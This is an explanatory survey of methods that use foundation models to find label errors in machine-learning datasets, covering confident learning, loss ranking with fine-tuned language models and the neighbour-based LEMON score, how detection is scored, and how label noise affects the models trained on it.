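# Using foundation models to find labelling errors, and what labelling errors do to the models trained on them

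## Label errors, foundation models and how detection is scored

A label is the answer attached to an example in a dataset, such as the name of the animal in a photograph, the photograph's caption, the reply a rater preferred, or the final answer to a mathematics problem. Machine-learning models train on labels, and developers test finished models against them. Some of these labels are wrong. *AQuA*, a benchmark for label-checking methods by Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, treats a dataset as pairs (x, y), where x is the example and y its label. Each example also has a true label y*, which users of the dataset do not see, and y is a label error whenever it differs from y*.

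One review in IMDB, a dataset of film reviews for training and testing sentiment classifiers, includes the sentence "The ending made my heart jump up into my throat" and recommends the film, but it is labelled "negative". A language model found the mistake, and crowd workers confirmed it (Chong, Hong and Manning, *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, 2022). The labels in this dataset come from the reviewers' own scores, so nobody had to read the text to assign them. A score of four or less out of ten counts as negative (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). Other errors come from unclear guidelines, experts who are unsure, crowd workers who rush to earn more, or definitions that change after the labelling, as the medical definition of sepsis has.

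Checking every label in a large dataset by hand costs too much. Can large pretrained models find the errors, and do the errors that remain in training data harm the models trained on it?

### Errors and reasonable disagreement

Careful people sometimes disagree about an example, so a label that some of them would reject isn't necessarily an error. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate such disagreements from errors. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or leaves it open, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if no reason for it was still accepted by the annotator who had written that reason.

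In one pair, the first sentence gives the price of a newspaper preprint as perhaps "as low as 5 or 6 cents" and the second puts it at up to $5. Two annotators answered that the first sentence leaves the matter open, one chose entailment and one contradiction. The last two later withdrew their answers, so both labels counted as errors. Yet two colleagues had accepted the reason for "contradiction", and by a majority vote of peers that label would have stood. Over the whole set, 129 of 878 distinct labels failed their authors' review, and the pairs still kept 1.5 acceptable labels each on average. (The pairs came from a collection chosen for disagreement, so ordinary data should contain less of both.)

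*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reports that ambiguous items were roughly nine times more likely to be mislabelled when labels were judged against a consensus shared by all labellers, but slightly less likely when they were judged against each labeller's own view. A detector that flags ambiguous items can therefore score well or badly on the same data, depending on which standard defines an error.

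### Uniform and systematic noise

Label noise refers to the label errors in a dataset as a whole, and the noise rate is the share of labels that are wrong. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes three types of label noise. In uniform (or symmetric) noise, every label has the same chance of being replaced at random. In class-conditional noise, the chance depends on the true class. For example, a leopard is more likely to be labelled "jaguar" than "bathtub" (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, *Confident Learning*, 2019). In instance-dependent noise, the chance also depends on the individual example. A blurry X-ray, for instance, is more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one (*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, 2026). Errors that depend on what the example contains are called systematic noise,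 and most human and model mistakes are of this kind.

Researchers often test detectors by changing labels in a clean dataset and keeping a list of the changes. This is convenient, but the results may not carry over to real errors. Kuan and Mueller (2022), in *Model-Agnostic Label Quality Scoring to Detect Real-World Label Errors*, tested a score that ignores the given label and measures only how unsure a classifier is about the picture. On one set of real human labels, errors were 5.77 times as common among the 100 labels it ranked most suspect as in the dataset overall. With artificial errors on the same kind of picture, they were only 0.10 times as common, far worse than picking at random. People presumably mislabel pictures that are hard to classify, while artificial noise is just as likely to change the label of an easy one.

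### Confident learning and the 2021 audit

Before researchers turned to foundation models, the leading general method was confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang published in 2019. It begins by training an ordinary classifier on the suspect dataset. A large network can memorise wrong labels, so each example's predicted probabilities must come from a classifier that was not trained on it. The usual solution is to split the data into four parts, train on three and predict the fourth, and repeat until every part has been predicted.

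The method then sets the threshold for each class j to the average probability of j over all examples whose given label is j. An example with another label counts as a probable j if its probability of j reaches that threshold. If several classes qualify, the method chooses the most probable one. Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "fox", and a photograph labelled "fox" gets 0.85 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The method counts it as a dog mislabelled as a fox. Separate thresholds are necessary because classifiers are overconfident about some classes, and with a single cut-off most of the suspected errors would involve those classes.

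These counts fill a grid, the "confident joint", with given labels down the side and presumed true labels across the top. Examples that reach no threshold drop out, so the method scales each row back up to the number of examples with that given label. If 100 photographs have the label "fox" and the grid has 60 under "fox" and 20 under "dog", the scaled figures are 75 and 25. Dividing every cell by the size of the dataset gives an estimate of the joint distribution of given and true labels, which is the probability of each combination. The cells where the two labels differ add up to the estimated noise rate.

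Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds label errors exactly if the noise is class-conditional, if members of a class are more likely to get that class's label than members of any other class are, and if errors in the predicted probabilities are too small to move them across a threshold. The blurry X-ray violates the first condition. The classifier also learns what a fox is from the labels being checked, a problem that no threshold removes. If annotators had labelled most of the coyotes as foxes, the classifier would too.

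In the 2021 audit, Northcutt and colleagues applied confident learning to ten well-known test sets. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample when there were too many to review them all. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

| Test set | Content | Flags checked | Confirmed wrong | Estimated noise rate |
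|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 15 (15%) | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 275 | 54 (20%) | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 2,235 | 585 (26%) | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs, 256 classes | 2,360 | 458 (19%) | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 2,916 (54%) | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | doodles | 2,500 | 1,870 (75%) | 10.12% |
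| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 82 (88%) | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 725 (55%) | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 1,000 | 732 (73%) | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 275 (90%) | 1.35% |

The average noise rate of 3.3% includes a good deal of disagreement. Most workers agreed on a replacement for 1,428 of the 2,916 ImageNet labels in the table, but for only 173 of the 725 IMDB labels. However, the workers saw only examples that the algorithm had flagged. When experts examined 1,000 unflagged ImageNet photographs, one from each class, they found something wrong with 16% of the labels, which raised the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to about 20%. In more than half of these cases, two labels applied to the photograph, and only 3.2% of the 1,000 photographs had a clearly better label, so the 20% estimate holds only under a broad definition of error.

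In the same audit, correcting the ImageNet labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 image models. But on just the photographs whose labels were corrected, switching from the original labels to the corrected ones almost reversed the order. NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger networks had reproduced the annotators' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues could not tell whether this came from errors in the training data or from developers repeatedly tuning against the same flawed test labels.

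### Foundation models and their dependence on task labels

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on broad data and that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Its examples were the language models BERT and GPT-3 and the image-and-text model CLIP. Pretraining, the first, broad stage of training, generally relies on self-supervision, in which the answers come from the data itself (the next word of a text, for instance), so nobody has to label it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. In zero-shot use, the model receives instructions but no labelled examples of the task.

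A foundation model represents an image or a text as a list of numbers called an embedding, and similar items have embeddings that are close together. CLIP places images and texts in the same space, so the distance between a photograph and its caption is some evidence of whether they match.

Such a model gives label checking knowledge from outside the suspect dataset. There are roughly four degrees to which it may still depend on the suspect labels.

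**Fine-tuning on the suspect dataset** is the approach closest to confident learning. Chong and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained language model on the task's labels, then rank unseen examples by the probability the model assigns to their given labels, lowest first. The model already knows English from pretraining, but it still learns the task from the given labels, including the wrong ones.

**Comparing frozen embeddings** requires no training on the task. This method flags a label as suspect when it differs from the labels of the example's nearest neighbours, assuming that similar examples share a true label. *LEMON* (Zhang, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to images and captions. One version tunes its settings on a few hundred labels that people have already checked, and another uses fixed settings.

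**Zero-shot relabelling** means asking a model to label an example itself, or to judge the existing label, and flagging any disagreement. In the sentence-pair experiment, Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked errors better than the specialised detection methods did, but worse than people did.

**The pattern of many models' answers** is the most indirect evidence. If the strongest models agree with one another on a question but disagree with the answer key (the answers a test treats as correct), the key's answer to that question is worth rechecking.

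Task-specific supervision means training or tuning on labels for the task whose labels are in doubt. Fine-tuning on the suspect dataset requires it, as does the tuned version of LEMON. The other methods do not, as long as nobody adjusts a prompt or threshold against checked labels, but some of them still depend on the dataset's labels. Embedding comparisons treat the neighbours' labels as votes, so they miss a mistake shared by the whole neighbourhood. Methods based on answer patterns may need the answer key to establish which models are strong. Zero-shot relabelling can do without the dataset's labels altogether, unless the dataset was in the model's pretraining data.

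### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong. Recall is the share of wrong labels that the detector flags. Suppose 300 of 10,000 labels are wrong, and a detector catches 80% of the wrong labels while flagging 5% of the correct ones.

| | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 485 | 725 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 9,215 | 9,275 |
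| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

Recall is 80%, but precision is 33%, because only 240 of the 725 flagged labels are wrong. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 32 to 1, so flagging even a small fraction of them produces many false alarms. The same detector would have a precision of 87% if 3,000 of the labels were wrong, and 14% if only 100 were.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) covers several methods that use the output of a pretrained object detector to find labelling errors in Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. A baseline with no ranking caught every error, but its precision was only 0.64%. Ranking the candidates by a simple score and keeping those above a threshold raised precision to about 21% but missed more than half of the errors. Kuan and Mueller argue that precision matters more than recall in large datasets, because an analyst with millions of examples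 will struggle to review even 1% of them.

False alarms also distort noise rates estimated by counting flagged labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) state in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* that the share of labels flagged is exactly the true noise rate multiplied by recall and divided by precision. In the example above, that is 3% × 0.80 / 0.33, or about 7.25%, which is more than twice the true rate.

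### AUROC and AUPR

Most detectors produce a score and leave the threshold to the user, so researchers also want a measure that covers all thresholds. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the share of correct labels flagged. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The noise rate does not affect it. If the detector in the example gave only a yes or a no, its AUROC would be a fairly high 0.875, even though most of the labels it flags are correct.

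Confident learning remains strong by this measure. Li and colleagues ran it in 11 noisy settings in 2026 and found an average AUROC of 0.969 and a precision of 0.85, but this required training four extra models. They showed that the extra training matters because, once a network had memorised the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10, its own loss on each example (higher for labels it gives a lower probability) separated wrong labels from right ones with an AUROC of only about 0.75.

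AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, does depend on the noise rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out that a random ranking has an AUPR equal to the share of positives, which in label checking is the noise rate. An AUPR of 0.6 is twenty times chance when 3% of labels are wrong but only twice chance when 30% are, so values from different datasets are not directly comparable.

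McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that AUROC weighs every false alarm equally, whereas AUPR weighs those near the top of the ranking more heavily. They argue that the choice of metric should depend on the use, not on how rare the positives are. They dispute the view that AUPR is simply the better metric when positives are rare, which many researchers have taken from Saito and Rehmsmeier's recommendation of precision-recall curves for such data. AUPR's emphasis suits a reviewer who will read only the first few hundred flags, but it can favour improvements in the parts of a dataset where errors are already common over improvements in the rest.

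Chong and colleagues prefer AUPR for a more practical reason. Measuring true recall on a real dataset requires rechecking all of it, which people seldom do, so the number of wrong labels usually has to be estimated. An error in that estimate changes every method's AUPR by the same ratio, so methods can still be compared on the same dataset, but its effect on AUROC is less regular. The estimate can be far off. The experts' sample of unflagged ImageNet photographs implies that the 2021 audit caught only between a quarter and a third of the label errors, under the audit's broad definition of an error.

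## Film reviews and tweets: ranking examples by a language model's loss

Chong and colleagues rank held-out examples by a fine-tuned language model's loss, and their method beat confident learning on all six of their test sets. However, it assumes that wrong labels have high loss, and later work has found conditions in which many do not.

### The procedure

Datasets for text classification usually come in three parts: a training split, a validation split for choosing between trained models, and a test split for the final score. Chong and colleagues fine-tune a pretrained language model on the training split, wrong labels included. For each example in a held-out split they then compute the loss

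L = −log p(y | x),

where x is the text, y is its label in the dataset, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that label. A person checks the examples from the highest loss down, for as long as the budget allows.

Take two film reviews labelled "negative". If the model gives that label a probability of 0.02 for the first review, the loss is −log 0.02, or about 3.91. If it gives 0.95 for the second, the loss is about 0.05. The first review goes near the top of the list and the second near the bottom. (Sorting by probability, lowest first, would give the same order. The loss is just the number that training already minimises.)

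The method still uses task labels, both to train the model and to choose among training runs. Chong and colleagues chose among 25 runs by how well each one matched the validation labels, which may also be wrong. The choice of pretrained model matters a lot too. When they compared 13 language models on tweets, those with a lower loss on the task found errors with higher precision (r² = 0.94). For most of the other experiments they used DeBERTa-v3-base, a compromise between performance and training speed.

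### Results on six test sets

The IMDB film reviews and Amazon product reviews contain errors that arose naturally. Recon is a set of 1,279 legal documents labelled by both non-experts and experts. TweetNLP gives the part of speech of each word in 1,827 tweets, and SNLI contains sentence pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. For TweetNLP and SNLI, Chong and colleagues took the errors from disagreements between annotators. The table gives the AUPR of each method.

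| Test set | Source of the errors | Confident learning | Loss, one model | Loss, three models averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | natural | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Amazon | natural | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Recon | non-experts | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| TweetNLP-5 | individual annotators, 5% of labels | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| TweetNLP-M | majority of crowd workers, 20.5% of labels | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
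| SNLI-5 | individual annotators, 5% of labels | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

The IMDB and Amazon figures cover only the top of each ranking, because checking all 25,000 test reviews in each dataset would have cost too much. Crowd workers checked 1,310 IMDB reviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews per method. The calculation assumes that 5% of the labels are wrong, or 1,250 in each dataset. The 1,000 Amazon reviews could include at most 80% of these errors, so even a perfect ranking would have scored 0.80. Precision among the checked reviews is easier to interpret. With three models, it was 69% on IMDB and 66% on Amazon, compared with 41% and 51% for confident learning.

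However, at least three of the five workers agreed on a replacement for only 328 of the 909 IMDB labels that workers rejected. Some of the other 581 reviews are probably mixed. If only those 328 labels count as errors, precision falls to 25%, compared with 14% for confident learning.

The table also compares strong models with weak ones. Confident learning uses a classifier's probabilities to flag examples, and the classifiers here were simple: FastText, a small word-based model, for the reviews, and a two-layer network for the tweets and sentence pairs. When Chong and colleagues applied confident learning to the language models' own probabilities, the results were close to those from loss alone. AUPR rose from 0.61 to 0.62 on SNLI-5 and did not change on either version of TweetNLP. On IMDB, the combination flagged 316 reviews, of which 276 were mislabelled, and the 316 reviews with the highest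 loss also included 276 mislabelled ones. On Amazon, the combination did slightly worse than loss alone. Most of the improvement therefore came from the pretrained model rather than from the rule for turning its probabilities into flags.

Averaging the probabilities of the three best training runs improved error detection most on SNLI-5 and made no difference on TweetNLP-M. The runs varied more in how well they found errors than in how well they did the task, even when only the random seed differed. Chong and colleagues suspect that each run learns different accidental patterns from noisy labels, and that averaging partly cancels these out.

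### Better crowd work, fewer confirmed errors

These scores depend on the workers who decide what counts as an error. Chong and colleagues first used the 2021 audit's procedure and found that some workers were cheating. Workers in the audit had spent an average of at most five seconds on each review. The new procedure added a qualifying test, hidden questions with known answers, a restriction to six English-speaking countries and a target wage of $10 an hour. Workers then spent an average of at least 12 seconds. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.13 to 0.46 on IMDB and from 0.01 to 0.56 on Amazon.

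The new workers also confirmed fewer errors among the same flagged reviews, 541 instead of 725 for IMDB and 510 instead of 732 for Amazon, so the audit's precision estimates for these two datasets were probably too high. On 100 reviews that experts also judged, the new workers agreed with the experts on 72 and the old workers on 52. But the new workers may have been too lenient, because they wrongly accepted 17 labels, compared with 5 for the old workers.

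### Realistic noise from annotators' disagreements

Chong and colleagues wanted known errors that resemble human mistakes more closely than random changes do, so they used datasets that keep several people's labels for the same example and added errors in three ways. The simplest replaces some final labels with a dissenting annotator's labels. Another picks an annotator at random, adopts all of that person's dissenting labels, and repeats this until the dataset reaches the intended noise rate, so that one person's misreading of the guidelines shows up throughout the data. The third uses the label most crowd workers chose and treats the experts' labels as the truth.

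Four fifths of the errors in TweetNLP-5 are labels from dissenting workers. SNLI does not record who gave which label, so most of the errors in SNLI-5 are minority labels from pairs on which five annotators split three to two. TweetNLP-M uses the crowd's majority labels, which differ from the experts' labels on 20.5% of words.

Chong and colleagues compared the kinds of noise by measuring how far, on average, the losses of wrong labels would have to move to match the losses of correct ones (the Wasserstein distance). On TweetNLP the distance was 5.62 for uniform noise, 3.44 for dissenting workers and 2.33 for the crowd majority. On IMDB it was 5.04 for uniform noise and 2.67 for real errors, so real errors look much more like the human noise than like uniform noise. A detector had already flagged the real errors in this comparison, and the losses of unflagged errors may be even closer to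 those of correct labels.

Human noise is harder to detect because a model can learn it. A randomly changed label contradicts what the model learns from similar examples. But if crowd workers regularly mislabel a certain kind of word, the mistake becomes a pattern in the training data, and the model will give the wrong label a high probability on new examples. The AUPR scores fit this explanation. The three-model result is nearly 14 times chance on TweetNLP-5, where a random ranking scores 0.05, but only 2.3 times chance on TweetNLP-M, where a random ranking scores about 0.20.

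Earlier work had suggested that pretraining makes models robust to label noise. Chong and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa on TweetNLP at noise rates from 0 to 20% and found that this held for uniform and class-conditional noise. Accuracy on the experts' labels stayed high with those kinds of noise but fell steadily as human noise increased. With the harder kinds of noise, accuracy appeared to rise when the test labels were as noisy as the training labels. On TweetNLP-M, the model they selected scored 89.3% on the crowd's test labels but 82.0% on the experts'.

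Correcting the highest-loss validation and test labels barely helped in that case. The measured score fell to 88.5%, still more than six points too high. The correction worked much better on a version of IMDB with 5% of its labels deliberately changed, where the measured score rose from 90.1% to 95.1%, matching the selected model's true accuracy. Correcting the validation labels also helped select a better model, with a true accuracy of 95.1% instead of 94.2%.

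### When wrong labels have low loss

A model that has memorised a wrong label gives it a low loss. Li and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-base on news articles with human labels, 37.8% of them wrong, and then ranked the training examples by loss. The AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Memorisation takes time, so loss can be more useful early in training. On the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.98 after two passes through the data, although the loss of a fully trained image model is a weak signal there. Chong and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking only held-out examples. Checking the training split in the same way would require rotating the held-out portion, as confident learning does.

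Holding examples out does not help if the same mistake occurs throughout the dataset. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) audited a dataset of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories. Seven student volunteers checked every page over about two years. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong, although about half of the mislabelled pages fit none of the categories. Of the pages labelled "letter", 31% were mislabelled, and most of those that fit another category were memos.

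A model trained on these pages learns to call such memos letters. The best published accuracy on the dataset is 98.8%, which is possible only if the model reproduces almost nine in ten of the wrong test labels. (Duplicates make this easier, since over a third of the test pages have a near-copy in the training split.)

Larson and Leach argue that loss ranking and confident learning both assume that errors are rare. They tested only confident learning, which found between 10.5% and 22.8% of the wrong test labels, depending on the model. In the test closest to loss ranking, they sorted the pages by a label-quality score and took as many from the top as there were wrong labels. Between 34.5% and 40.0% of those pages had wrong labels, about three times the share in the whole test split. The ranking helped, but a better model hardly improved it. The share was 37.2% with AlexNet, whose predictions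 matched 89.3% of the test labels, and 39.1% with LayoutLMv3, whose predictions matched 94.8%. Better models had found errors in the tweets with higher precision, but on these pages a model presumably matches more labels partly because it reproduces more of the mistakes.

### When correct labels have high loss

The opposite failure affects rare examples. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) warns that methods for handling noise can easily fail on them because there are too few labels to learn from. Dropping rare examples makes the trained model worse on new data, so the paper recommends collecting several labels for each one.

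*Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (2021) shows theoretically that, among examples given the same label, correctly labelled ones have lower losses than mislabelled ones, provided that the model is close to the ideal one and that, roughly, each class's correct label is still its most common one. This may not hold across different labels, because a correctly labelled example in a rare class can have a higher loss than a mislabelled example in a common class. The paper therefore recommends ranking each class separately and averaging each example's loss over the course of training.

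Li and Wang (2026) show in *Beyond Small-Loss* that a single ranking for all classes can fail badly. They trained small classifiers on the fixed outputs of large pretrained image models, using 25,331 photographs of skin lesions covering eight diagnoses. The most common diagnosis had 54 times as many photographs as the rarest. They then changed labels to similar diagnoses at a rate of 40% and applied Co-Teaching, a method in which two networks train together and each selects low-loss examples for the other.

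The resulting classifier recognised no test images of dermatofibroma, vascular lesions or squamous cell carcinoma (a skin cancer), although its overall accuracy was 68%. A classifier trained in the ordinary way on all the noisy labels recognised between 50% and 72% of the images in each of these classes. Rare classes already had high losses, and the changed labels raised those losses further, so the selection removed these classes from training. On blood cell images, where the classes were much closer in number of examples, Co-Teaching did not fail in this way and did better than ordinary training.

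The noise in this experiment was artificial, and loss was still somewhat useful for identifying correct labels. The loss distributions of right and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%, but in a single pass, 82% of the labels that Li and Wang selected for low loss were correct. Selecting the labels that matched the classifier's own prediction gave 79%. The damage came from repeatedly leaving out high-loss examples without regard to their class. A person who reviews the high-loss examples only wastes some time on correct labels from rare classes, whereas automatic removal can discard most of the examples the model has to learn from.

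A milder version occurs with text. Shevchenko and Bruches (2026), in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models*, fine-tuned a Russian language model on 8,524 sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable Russian. They removed the 1,234 sentences whose labels had the lowest average probability during training, a method similar to ranking by loss. Of these, 1,160 came from the smaller "unacceptable" class. The model's F1 score, averaged over the two classes, fell from 0.664 to 0.644. Removing the same number of sentences at random lowered it to 0.630, so the method did better than random removal but worse than removing nothing. Each result comes from a single run, and nobody checked how many of the removed labels were wrong.

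### Bias in a cleaned benchmark

Chong and colleagues recommend loss ranking for cleaning validation data, but warn against using it to clean a benchmark for comparing different model families. The cleaned benchmark may favour models similar to the one used to clean it, though they did not measure this effect.

Suppose a test set has 1,000 examples, 40 of them with wrong labels. Models A and B each reproduce 10 of the wrong labels, with no overlap, and answer everything else correctly. Both have a true accuracy of 99%, and both score 97% on the original labels. If people then correct every wrong label that A disagrees with, the only errors left are the 10 that A reproduces, so A scores 100%. B scores 98%, because it is marked wrong on the 10 remaining errors and on its own 10 mistakes. The labels are now more accurate, but two equally good models appear to be two points apart.

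## Images and captions: comparing each pair with its neighbours

Ranking by loss works poorly on captions. Zhang and colleagues mismatched 40% of the captions in four datasets, fine-tuned captioning models on the data, and scored each pair by its loss during training. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.54 on three of the datasets and 0.69 on the fourth. Comparing embeddings from a pretrained model gave better results on all four, without any training on the captions.

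### The distance between an image and its caption

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, which output embeddings of the same length. Its training task is to predict which caption belongs to which image, so training moves each image's embedding towards its own caption and away from other captions. The distance between an image x and a caption y is

d_mm(x, y) = 1 − cos(angle between their embeddings),

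where "mm" stands for "multimodal". The distance is 0 if the two embeddings point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

CLIP similarity flags the pairs with the largest distances between image and caption. When Zhang and colleagues swapped captions at random in Flickr30k and MSCOCO, two collections of captioned photographs, this method found the swaps with an AUROC of 0.995. Random swaps are easy to detect because the wrong caption usually describes something quite different. When the swapped captions shared a noun, the AUROC fell to 0.948 on Flickr30k and 0.921 on MSCOCO.

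Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of this distance, but it proves little, so the case for CLIP similarity rests on experiments. The theorem states that if small changes in a label move its embedding only slightly, a slightly wrong label cannot be much closer to the image than the right label is, which does not mean that the wrong label is farther away. A text network that gave every caption the same embedding would satisfy the theorem but could not detect any errors.

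CLIP similarity measures each pair in isolation, so it depends entirely on how well the model relates words to pictures. On chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, its AUROC was only 0.641, even with BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and text.

### Votes from neighbouring images

Comparing an image's label with the labels of similar images can help find errors without matching words to pictures. *Detecting Corrupted Labels Without Training a Model to Predict* (Zhu, Dong and Liu, 2021) introduced SimiFeat, which embeds each image with a pretrained model and looks up the labels of its ten nearest neighbours. A simple version flags an image if its label differs from the most common label among these neighbours.

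A second version ranks images by the cosine similarity between the given label and the mix of labels among the image's neighbours. If an image labelled "dog" has six neighbours labelled "fox" and four labelled "dog", its score is 0.4 / √(0.6² + 0.4²), or 0.55. If the neighbours were instead four dogs, three foxes and three cats, the score would be 0.69, because no other label would be more common than "dog". SimiFeat then uses how often neighbours' labels agree to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong, and flags that many of the lowest-scoring images.

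Using more neighbours gives more votes but makes it less likely that they all share the image's true class. With CLIP embeddings, 64% of CIFAR-10 images belonged to the same class as all their neighbours, but only 20% of CIFAR-100 images did. The vote can still be correct when the neighbours are mixed, as long as the right class is the most common among them. On human labelling errors, the ranking version reached an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.87 on CIFAR-10 and 0.79 on CIFAR-100. Confident learning, using a classifier trained on the same embeddings, scored 0.70 and 0.68.

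SimiFeat needs labels that repeat exactly, such as "dog". Two people who photograph the same train will rarely write the same caption.

### The LEMON score

LEMON solves this problem by measuring how far apart two captions are instead of asking whether they are identical. Its score is

s = d_mm(x, y) + β·s_n + γ·s_m,

and a higher score means a more suspect pair. To compute s_n, the method finds the k images closest to x and averages the distance between their captions and y. To compute s_m, it finds the k captions closest to y and averages the distance between their images and x. The numbers β and γ set how much each average counts.

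Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a train captioned "This is a plane from the front view". Similar photographs have captions about trains, so s_n is large, and similar captions belong to photographs of planes, so s_m is large.

Some neighbours are better evidence than others, so LEMON weights them:

s_n = (1/k) Σ d(y, y_j) · exp(−τ₁·d(x, x_j)) · exp(−τ₂·d_mm(x_j, y_j)).

Here x_j and y_j are the image and caption of neighbour j. The factor with τ₁ reduces the weight of neighbours that are far from x. The factor with τ₂ reduces the weight of neighbours whose own image and caption are far apart, since their captions are probably wrong. The formula for s_m is the same with images and captions swapped.

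The version with fixed settings uses k = 30, β = γ = 5, τ₁ = 0.1 and τ₂ = 5. The table applies these settings to the train example, except that k = 2 and the distances are invented. "Search distance" is the distance used to select the neighbour, and "compared distance" is the one used in the average.

| Neighbour | Search distance | Its own image–caption distance | Weight | Compared distance | Product |
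|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar photo: train, captioned as a train | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.364 | 0.6 | 0.219 |
| Similar photo: train, captioned as a plane | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.018 | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Similar caption: plane, with a photo of a plane | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.364 | 0.7 | 0.255 |
| Similar caption: plane, with a photo of a plane | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.361 | 0.6 | 0.216 |

The averages are s_n = 0.110 and s_m = 0.236. If the photograph is 0.8 from its caption, the score is 0.8 + 5 × 0.110 + 5 × 0.236, or about 2.53. With a correct caption and comparable distances, the same photograph would score about 0.6.

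The other train captioned as a plane gets almost no weight, so the match between its wrong caption and the one under test has little effect. But this neighbour still lowers the average about as much as one in full agreement would, because LEMON divides by k and not by the sum of the weights. If that photograph had a correct caption, the score would be 3.07 instead of 2.53. The proximity weight hardly matters at these settings, because even a neighbour at a distance of 1 keeps 90% of its weight.

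Several older methods are special cases of LEMON. With β and γ at zero, it reduces to CLIP similarity. With class labels and a large β, and without s_m or weights, it becomes Deep k-NN, which ranks images by the share of their neighbours that have a different label. The simple version of SimiFeat uses nearly the same neighbour vote, but repeats it on randomly altered copies of the images.

### When neighbours give a useful signal

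Zhang and colleagues prove that, under several assumptions, s_m without its weights ranks wrong pairs above right ones more often than chance. They assume that distances between images are independent and normally distributed, with mean μ₂ and variance σ₂² if the images show the same thing, and mean μ₁ and variance σ₁² otherwise. They also assume that the share p of neighbours with wrong captions is the same everywhere, and that captions with different meanings belong to images that show different things. Finally, they assume that if a caption is wrong for its image, no other image that shows the same thing has an equivalent caption.

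Let ζ be the share of a caption's neighbours that are paraphrases of it, and let a = E[ζ](1 − p) be the expected share that are both paraphrases and correctly paired. Then

AUROC = Φ(a(μ₁ − μ₂) / σ), where
σ² = [aσ₂² + (2 − a)σ₁²]/k + Var(ζ)(1 − p)²(μ₁ − μ₂)²,

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reasoning is that a correctly captioned image is close to a share a of the images it is compared with, while a wrongly captioned image is close to none of them. The AUROC exceeds 0.5 if some neighbours are correctly captioned, some are paraphrases, and images of the same thing are closer on average than other images are.

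For example, suppose that k = 30, ζ has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.04, the standard deviations are 0.1, and the two means differ by 0.1. The AUROC is then 0.85 if 40% of the neighbours are wrong and 0.65 if 80% are. Even very noisy neighbours contain some information if their errors are unrelated.

The assumption that distances are normally distributed fits class labels better than captions. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, statistical tests on samples of 100 distances found no departure from normality. For captions, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write 50 paraphrases of each of 20 captions, and the distances to the paraphrases looked normal for only eight of the 20.

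The assumption about equivalent captions matters more, because it rules out repeated mistakes. If many trains have captions about planes, a miscaptioned train will have other trains among the images it is compared with. Once trains make up more than a fraction a of those images, the unweighted score rates the miscaptioned train as less likely to be an error than a correctly captioned plane. The image–caption distance can still reveal the error, but only if CLIP can distinguish trains from planes.

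AI-written captions can repeat a mistake whenever a certain visual feature is present. *Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) uses existing foundation models to find such patterns across a dataset and describe them in words.

A correct caption for a rare subject resembles an error when the dataset contains few paraphrases of it, because its neighbours provide little evidence that it is correct. Zhang and colleagues warn that LEMON may flag unusual concepts, dialect phrases and images from minority groups, and they recommend expert review over automatic removal.

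### Tuned and fixed settings on eight datasets

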